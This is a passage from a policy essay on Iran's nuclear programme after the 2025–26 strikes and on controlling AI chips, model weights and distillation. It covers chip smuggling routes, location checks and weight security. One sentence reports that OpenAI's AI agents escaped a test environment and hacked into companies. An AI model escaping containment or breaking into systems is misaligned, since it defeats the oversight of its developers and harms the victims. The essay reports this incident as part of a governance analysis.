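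The war also disrupted shipping, as Iran tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. An Iranian naval commander quoted in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) said that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day. The United States responded by blockading Iranian ports, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026).

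### Will Iran leave the treaty?

During the June 2025 war, Iran's foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to withdraw from the NPT, and members of parliament pressed for withdrawal again when the Europeans began to restore sanctions. Supporters of withdrawal in Tehran can point out that Iran was bombed even though it stayed in the treaty and admitted inspectors, while North Korea left and tested a weapon without being bombed. Ali Khamenei, who had said publicly that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, is dead, and his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has to weigh the case for withdrawal after two wars.

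Leaving the treaty would have serious disadvantages for Iran. It would embarrass Russia and China, which defend Iran partly as a member with a right to civilian nuclear power. It would also give the United States and Israel a reason to attack again before Iran had anything to deter them with. Iran would gain little extra secrecy, because it already keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. Threatening to leave may be more useful to Iran than leaving. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it had a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed.

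Iran and the United States still had no final agreement in early December. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks. Two days later Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks and that access to the bombed sites was not under consideration, as reported in Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, had already ruled out sending any enriched uranium abroad, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026). Diluting it inside Iran, as the memorandum proposed, might still be possible, but inspectors would have to see it first.

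### What would show that the campaign worked?

The most useful evidence would be a full count of the uranium. Even if inspectors found 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 44 kg would be enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure. Some containers may have leaked or be buried too deeply to reach, so the count might never account for all of it, but finding most of them sealed and undisturbed would greatly reduce the danger. If the tunnels were empty, it would mean that the attacks had destroyed the plants inspectors knew about while Iran kept the material for a quick bomb.

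Inspectors would also need to visit the new Isfahan enrichment plant, which they have never seen, and compare Iran's centrifuge production records with the wreckage and any surviving machines. The Institute for Science and International Security has suggested watching Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a likely place to rebuild. Eslami says Iran's own experts will reconstruct the damaged plants, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). If inspectors had regular access and found no enrichment by mid-2027, the Pentagon's estimate of a delay of up to two years would look sound, or even too low. Without access, satellite images of inactive ruins would show only that Iran was not rebuilding at those sites.

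A verified agreement to dilute the uranium and limit enrichment would be good evidence that the attacks had achieved something lasting, though it would have to be compared with what the February 2026 talks might have produced. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT or worked on a weapon, that would be evidence that the attacks had backfired. The absence of an Iranian bomb proves little, because American intelligence had judged before the first attack that Iran was not building one.

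## Which parts of AI could be kept from spreading, and for how long

The IAEA knows how much Iranian uranium is missing because its inspectors had measured nearly all of it, and because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place. An AI model is a computer file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and the owner may never find out. The chips that run these models are more like uranium, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones.

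### What could spread

To train a large model, a developer feeds enormous amounts of text and other data to a program running on many thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than training required.

Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn explain in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that Nvidia dominates chip design, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But accounting for every chip would still mean counting many chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000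 TPUs, chips designed by Google, in the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, the IAEA verified about 24,000 seals in all of 2025.

Weights can be stolen, but often the developer publishes them. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, modify it and run it privately. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that open-weight models have benefits, such as letting users keep their data private and pay only for computing. But the developer can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

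Training methods spread through scientific papers, shared code and people who change jobs. Like the engineers at Natanz, AI researchers know some things that aren't written down. A government can try to attract these researchers or restrict their work abroad, but it can't take away what they know.

Paid access is the easiest of the five to withdraw, because customers send their questions to the developer's computers, and the developer can check who is asking, refuse to answer, or switch the model off. Access can still spread the model's abilities, because a customer can train another model on its answers.

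| | Suppliers | Visibility | Ease of copying | Civilian use | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | A few states and companies | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Impossible; a plant has to enrich every kilogram | Mostly reactor fuel | Yes, if the owner ships it out or dilutes it |
| AI chips | A handful of companies | Good for large data centres, poor for single chips | Very hard without an advanced factory | Very wide | Yes, if somebody can find them |
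| Model weights | A few developers for the best models, many for older ones | Almost none | Trivial | Very wide | No |
| Training methods | Many companies and universities | Good for published work, poor for company secrets | Easy once somebody writes them down | Very wide | No |
| Skilled people | Thousands, in many countries | Fair; employers are often public | Slow; training takes years | Very wide | No, though another employer can hire them |
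| Paid access | A few companies for the best models | Good for the provider, which can log requests | Customers can't copy the weights but can imitate the answers | Very wide | Yes, almost at once |

A RAND report that compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering treats regulating physical and non-physical assets as separate problems. By that division, chips are the only part of AI in the same category as uranium. Paid access is not physical, but it can still be controlled because the developer never hands over the model.

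### The argument over the nuclear comparison

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, proposed guarding AI much as states guard the materials for weapons. Helen Toner describes the three parts of their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread, developers would secure the weights of any model that could help with a catastrophic attack, and technical safeguards would make models less useful to attackers.

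The plan is meant to stop terrorists and other malicious actors. For rivalry between great powers, the three authors instead propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear comparison is wrong. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. In their view, AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already got many of them into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were only partly enforceable even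 with a physical bottleneck.

Chips were still a bottleneck in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site is weak evidence of China's total capacity, but the gap suggests that catching up in chips takes years.

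Uranium enrichment is also within reach of more states than Horowitz and Kahn imply. If Kemp is right that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge on their own, nuclear nonproliferation has depended heavily on governments not wanting the weapon very much. That makes the comparison less encouraging for controlling AI, because going without advanced AI could do great harm to a country's economy, while going without a bomb does little.

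Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI is useful almost everywhere and isn't itself a weapon. Nuclear power, by contrast, supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about it have always involved the bomb. They add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old weapon changes the country's position in the world, whereas an old AI model just works less well than a new one. They accept that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but consider this unproven.

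The last point holds for economic or military competition, where each side's models matter relative to the other's, but it applies less well to misuse. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus remains just as dangerous after better models appear. In June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn wrote that nobody knew whether AI's contribution to weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical. For hacking, at least, that is no longer in doubt. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese open-weight model can build complete software attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic restricted access to the first model that could.

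For governance, Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. An airline follows aviation standards because it wants to land in other countries. A criminal with a downloaded model has no such reason to cooperate, so standards seem a better answer to careless companies than to deliberate attackers. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) had rejected the nuclear comparison two years earlier, though it called the IAEA's inspections "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s.

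### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that AI may make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should therefore indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

Her argument depends on a distinction between two policy targets. A frontier target is the best models at any given time, which need the largest clusters of chips and cost more every year. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. That ability may be extremely expensive to develop at first, but the cost of reproducing it then drops quickly.

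Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually the trace of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough, and they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. She thinks AI is heading that way, because work that needs a world-class data centre can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

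She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited controls that lengthen this period and better forecasts so that this work can start earlier.

Some advocates of nonproliferation would accept this. Toner says that when she presses them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two, or to be worried mainly about people losing control of AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control. She also concedes that very fast progress could leave too little time to adapt to anything.

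Her distinction explains why chip controls can be worthwhile even though they won't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. They could still limit how many companies or states can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier developer may use.

### What an agreement would have to verify

The controls discussed so far are ones a country could try to impose on others, but governments could also agree to limit themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more restrictive. It proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses.

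Any such agreement would need a count of large collections of chips. Inspectors could compare factory sales with declared data centres, much as the IAEA compares a state's records with its uranium. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, which is harder because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and it looks the same from outside either way.

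One solution is to build a reporting or limiting function into the chips. Toner thinks this could help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though it needs much more technical work. AI Frontiers has published a simpler proposal, in which both governments give auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies. Auditors would catch a breach by a company they were visiting but not one at a secret site, which was the IAEA's problem in Iraq before 1991. Stolen weights would be another gap, since a state that obtained a finished model would not need a training run that others could detect.

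The parties would also have to keep lowering the limit. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to produce today, and better methods halve that number every year. After three years, 12,500 chips would be enough. Each reduction in the limit would bring more data centres under inspection.

Nobody has come close to this yet. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

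The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it together (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). So many senior people in the industry had rarely agreed on anything of the kind, and they agreed that the means of verification don't yet exist.

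A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is close to Toner's idea of a buffer, but Altman would lengthen the buffer by slowing frontier development, while Toner would mostly delay the spread of what frontier developers had already built.

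In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* describes an unofficial dialogue, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, in which Americans and Chinese have discussed the spread of AI to non-state actors. Neither government wants terrorists to have these models, but the participants can't commit their governments. By early December 2026 none of these efforts had produced a binding international limit.

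### How fast the cost of using AI falls

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's measurements of how much it costs to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C dollars now, its cost after t years is therefore

C / 13ᵗ

so a task costing $1,000 costs about $77 a year later and $6 after two years.

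The cost falls faster than the average rate at first. It drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. The second row below assumes that the rate declines steadily between those two figures.

| | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall of 13-fold a year | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
| A newly achieved ability | $1,000 | About $30 | $3–4 |

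A test score is only a rough guide to useful work. One reader of the article objected that real tasks also include the cost of failed attempts and of people checking the results, and that these costs probably fall more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies may be charging less than it costs them to run their models. Roodman and Bye themselves say the numbers should not be read as exact. But even if costs fell much more slowly, a task that only a government could afford would soon be within reach of a small group.

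TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) makes clear that Epoch AI's figures cover the cost of running an existing model, not of training one. Frontier developers' own spending is rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that pays for serving customers, so it doesn't measure training costs either, but it shows why few companies can compete at the frontier even as their products get cheaper.

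A low price also doesn't mean that anyone can use a model for anything. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Both are closed models, so OpenAI can still turn a customer away. For an attacker whom every provider would refuse, the important date is when somebody publishes the weights of a capable enough model.

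### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each open-weight model, it identified when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

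The lag changes over time. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Officials should plan around the lag at release, because that is when an attacker gets the new ability.

Other measurements give longer gaps, particularly for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, including Barry's in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covers AISI's own hacking tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks.

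| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI's tests | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
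| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most here. Developers can see the public questions and prepare their models for them, deliberately or not, so a model may look closer to the frontier than it would on an unfamiliar task, which is a reason to trust the longer estimates more. The estimates also measure the lag from the day a closed model went on sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that warns defenders as soon as it finds a dangerous ability in its own tests could give them extra weeks or months.

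### What the remaining time is good for

Even after a large model's weights are published, running it takes expensive chips, and running thousands of copies takes a great many of them. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of misuse after they have failed to prevent it, though probably not for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer chips matched earlier frontier performance within a year.

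Leading developers also keep some advantages. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading developers' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good argument about business, but it is less reassuring about criminals. A criminal needs only a model that is good enough for one attack, and won't switch to a better one that refuses to help.

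Defenders with the newest model may be able to find and repair weaknesses before attackers with an older one can use them. Toner expects this to work in some cases, but a better model can't install the repairs on a hospital's computers or vaccinate anyone. Six months may be enough for a software company to fix its products, but it is far too short to replace a power grid's control systems or build vaccine factories. Governments that want those defences in time would have to start based on a forecast, before any model had the dangerous ability.

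## Enforcing limits on AI chips and models

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. It enforces these limits with licences, blacklists and prosecutions, much as it pursued nuclear suppliers. Its limits on AI models are newer and far less settled.

### The American rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. It bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and considers sales of the older H200 case by case. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s there even under licence, though it still earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

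Until recently, a Chinese company could easily get around limits on AI chips by buying them through a company in a country such as Singapore, or by renting chips in someone else's data centre without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses both methods. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user's headquarters or parent company is in the United States.

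The rule also requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

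12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be enough to serve many customers, but training one large model across them would be awkward. Operators that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to enforce a rule on remote access to AI chips that it didn't write. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), said they had never seen this before.

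At least one gap remains. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire, also of the Council, points out that American law doesn't forbid selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, and gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

### Estimating the smuggled chips

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled AI chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They had to work from press reports and online advertisements because nobody counts smuggled chips.

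They modelled two routes. Small shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. Larger operators set up a genuine cloud-computing business abroad, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of each order on to China. The two authors didn't know how many such fronts exist or how much each one buys, so they gave every unknown a range, based on reported cases where possible. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and adds up the chips each time. This shows how uncertain the total is, but it can't correct a wrong range.

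As a rough check, a search of three Chinese marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That estimate could be too high, because two dealers may advertise the same servers and a swindler may advertise servers that don't exist. It could also be too low, because a company that smuggles chips for its own use has no reason to advertise them.

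The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1–40%. If the median is right, perfect enforcement would have reduced China's new training capacity that year by about a tenth. Most of the rest came from chips that Nvidia could still sell legally and from Huawei's chips. The smuggled share has probably risen since, because the US government restricted the H20, the main legal Nvidia chip, in April 2025.

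### What the prosecutions cover

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. Investigators suspected that the servers had not gone where the buyers claimed. That November, prosecutors in Florida brought a case that included 400 older A100 chips. In December, the Justice Department announced a guilty plea in Houston over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that a group had exported or tried to export. Workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with labels from a made-up company.

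The largest case came in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of NBC's coverage.

These values can be converted into rough chip counts. CNAS cites a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s in servers, or $50,000 a chip.

| Case | Value | Approximate chips |
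|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | $390 million | 7,800 |
| Florida, November 2025 | – | 400 |
| Houston, December 2025 | $160 million | 3,200 |
| Justice Department, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | 50,000 |
| Total | | 61,400 |

The total of 61,400 chips is 44% of the median estimate for 2024, but this overstates the share because the cases extend beyond 2024. If smuggling continued at the same rate through 2025, the cases would cover 22% of 280,000 chips, or 4% without the March 2026 case. Newer chips also cost more than $50,000 each, which would reduce the numbers further, and some of the cases involve charges that no court has yet tested.

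Prosecutions also don't always keep chips from buyers. Many of the chips had left before anyone was charged, and a buyer who loses one order can usually place another.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, resembles the second route in the CNAS model so closely that investigators want to know whether it was a front. McGuire, drawing on the New York Times, reports that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company. Three weeks before the transfer, the United States had barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

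At $50,000 each, $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips. A single front company buying that many would matter more than dozens of dealers who label their parcels as tea or toys. But chips that stayed in Southeast Asia for Alibaba to rent would not be smuggled, since renting was legal on most readings of the rules at the time, though BIS now disputes some of those readings. The scale of the smuggling therefore depends on how many chips physically went on to China.

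Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, couldn't or wouldn't give that number to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. In May 2025 he had told reporters there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

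Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them, and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting them. His written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), lists a new chief compliance officer, a new vice president for intelligence and a new board committee on export controls. But McGuire says Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Other Nvidia customers reportedly went on supplying it, which suggests that a seller's blacklist has little effect unless it also binds the seller's customers.

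The committee also wants to question Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear on 17 December.

### Location checks, rewards and inspectors

TechSpot quoted Fist as saying that BIS can't tell which chips it should investigate. One remedy is to have each chip report its approximate location. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology needed for this was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

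A location check by "ping" relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, because it holds a secret key, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

200 × t / 2 = 100t km

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 km of it. A chip in mainland China, nearly 2,000 km away, would need about 20 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near Singapore. This check can't prove that a chip is in China, because network congestion can also slow a reply.

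Smugglers could keep a chip offline, but BIS would at least know which buyer to visit, because the chip wouldn't respond to location checks. They could also try to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer the checks from a permitted country. A chip that sits legally in Malaysia while engineers in Shenzhen use it would pass every check, so location checks can't replace the November rule on remote access.

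The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would require such a mechanism within a year of becoming law. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and the department could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips before they arrive. She is right that this is a basic flaw, and Commerce could fix it by scheduling the visits at random.

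The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's own staff told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking is feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account, but its actions support it. On 30 November it said that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it, since three security companies that endorsed it in June sell location technology.

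The chipmakers' better objection, which Nvidia made in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), is that hidden controls would give hackers a way in and damage confidence in American technology. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Foster also wanted a switch that disables unlicensed chips. A check that only reports a chip's location is much less intrusive, but a foreign buyer may not believe that the chip has no such switch.

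CNAS also recommends paying informants. The American stock market regulator gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects from their reports. At those rates, an informant would get $20–60 million from a $200 million penalty, which several of the 2024 cases could have produced. That might tempt an accountant at a front company in Singapore who would not otherwise contact a foreign government.

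More inspectors would help too. In 2025 BIS had a budget of $191 million, and the White House asked for $313 million. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three cases, while BIS spent about $55 million a year on enforcement.

It may not take a very high rate of detection to make smuggling unprofitable. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a deal. If m is the smuggler's profit margin, a deal stops paying when the chance of being fined exceeds

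m / (m + 2)

That is 9% with a 20% margin and 20% with a 50% margin. The calculation applies only to someone whose money an American court can reach. It matters little for a buyer in Shenzhen, just as the charges against Li Fangwei had little effect while he stayed in China.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Politico described this as Scott's first public support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A year earlier the White House had asked Congress to reject a different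 limit on Nvidia's exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

China had already denounced the three bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Stealing the weights

None of this protects a finished model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model. It also describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

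RAND's first recommendations are fairly ordinary. A developer should keep every copy of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, give fewer employees access, and hire outsiders to try to steal the weights. It should also watch for insider threats and make sure that no single failure exposes the weights. "Confidential computing", which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, is harder to implement. RAND thought that no developer could yet withstand attacks by the most capable governments, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

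The size of the file gives defenders some help. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the guarded system can send out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, a thief needs

10¹² / 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds

or nearly four months. A large service sends its customers far more text than that in total, so the developer would have to set a separate limit for each machine and inspect the traffic. An employee who walks out with a disk avoids the limit altogether.

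### Copying a model through its answers

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A few million good answers can be enough to train a weaker model to do much of what the stronger one does, without access to the stronger model's weights.

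Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They have a point, because American companies also distil models, usually their own, and no law forbids the method as such. However, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products, so doing so is a breach of contract. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither claim is supported by a measurement, and both sides have an interest in which one is believed.

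Policing it is difficult because each question looks like ordinary use. A developer that wants 10 million answers can spread the work over 20,000 accounts. Each account then asks 500 questions, as many as a busy programmer might ask in a few weeks. If a provider had 20 million customers and a detector that caught 90% of the false accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the honest ones, it would flag 18,000 false accounts and about 20,000 honest ones, so more than half of the accounts it banned would be honest.

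A wrongful ban does much less harm than a wrongful air strike, and a provider can ask suspicious customers for identification instead of banning them. Providers can also look for links between accounts, such as shared payment cards or near-identical questions. But resellers hide the real buyer, and people post AI models' answers online, where anyone can collect them. A provider could give shorter answers or conceal how the model reached them, but that would make its product worse for everyone.

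Distillation still requires chips, because the copier has to train and run a model. Chip controls therefore limit this route too, even if it needs far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch.

### The withdrawal order of June 2026

The American government has also used export controls to take models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

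An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these steps nevertheless amount to licensing. The argument is strong on the point that matters most to developers, because a prudent company will get approval first if the government can switch off its product days after launch, whatever the process is called in the order.

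In other ways the arrangement falls short of a licensing system. A company that wants to export a centrifuge part can look it up on a list, apply for a license and receive a decision. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for models, so outsiders couldn't tell what standards a model had to meet. Secrecy may protect details of a dangerous ability, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials are treating rival companies alike.

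The episode showed that a government can withdraw a closed model within days. It couldn't have withdrawn an open-weight model, and the best of those were only months behind.

The November chip rule makes the legal position odder still. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The repeal removed the only export control category written specifically for model weights, five months after the US government had used export law against two models.

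### Do controls slow a rival or speed up its substitutes?

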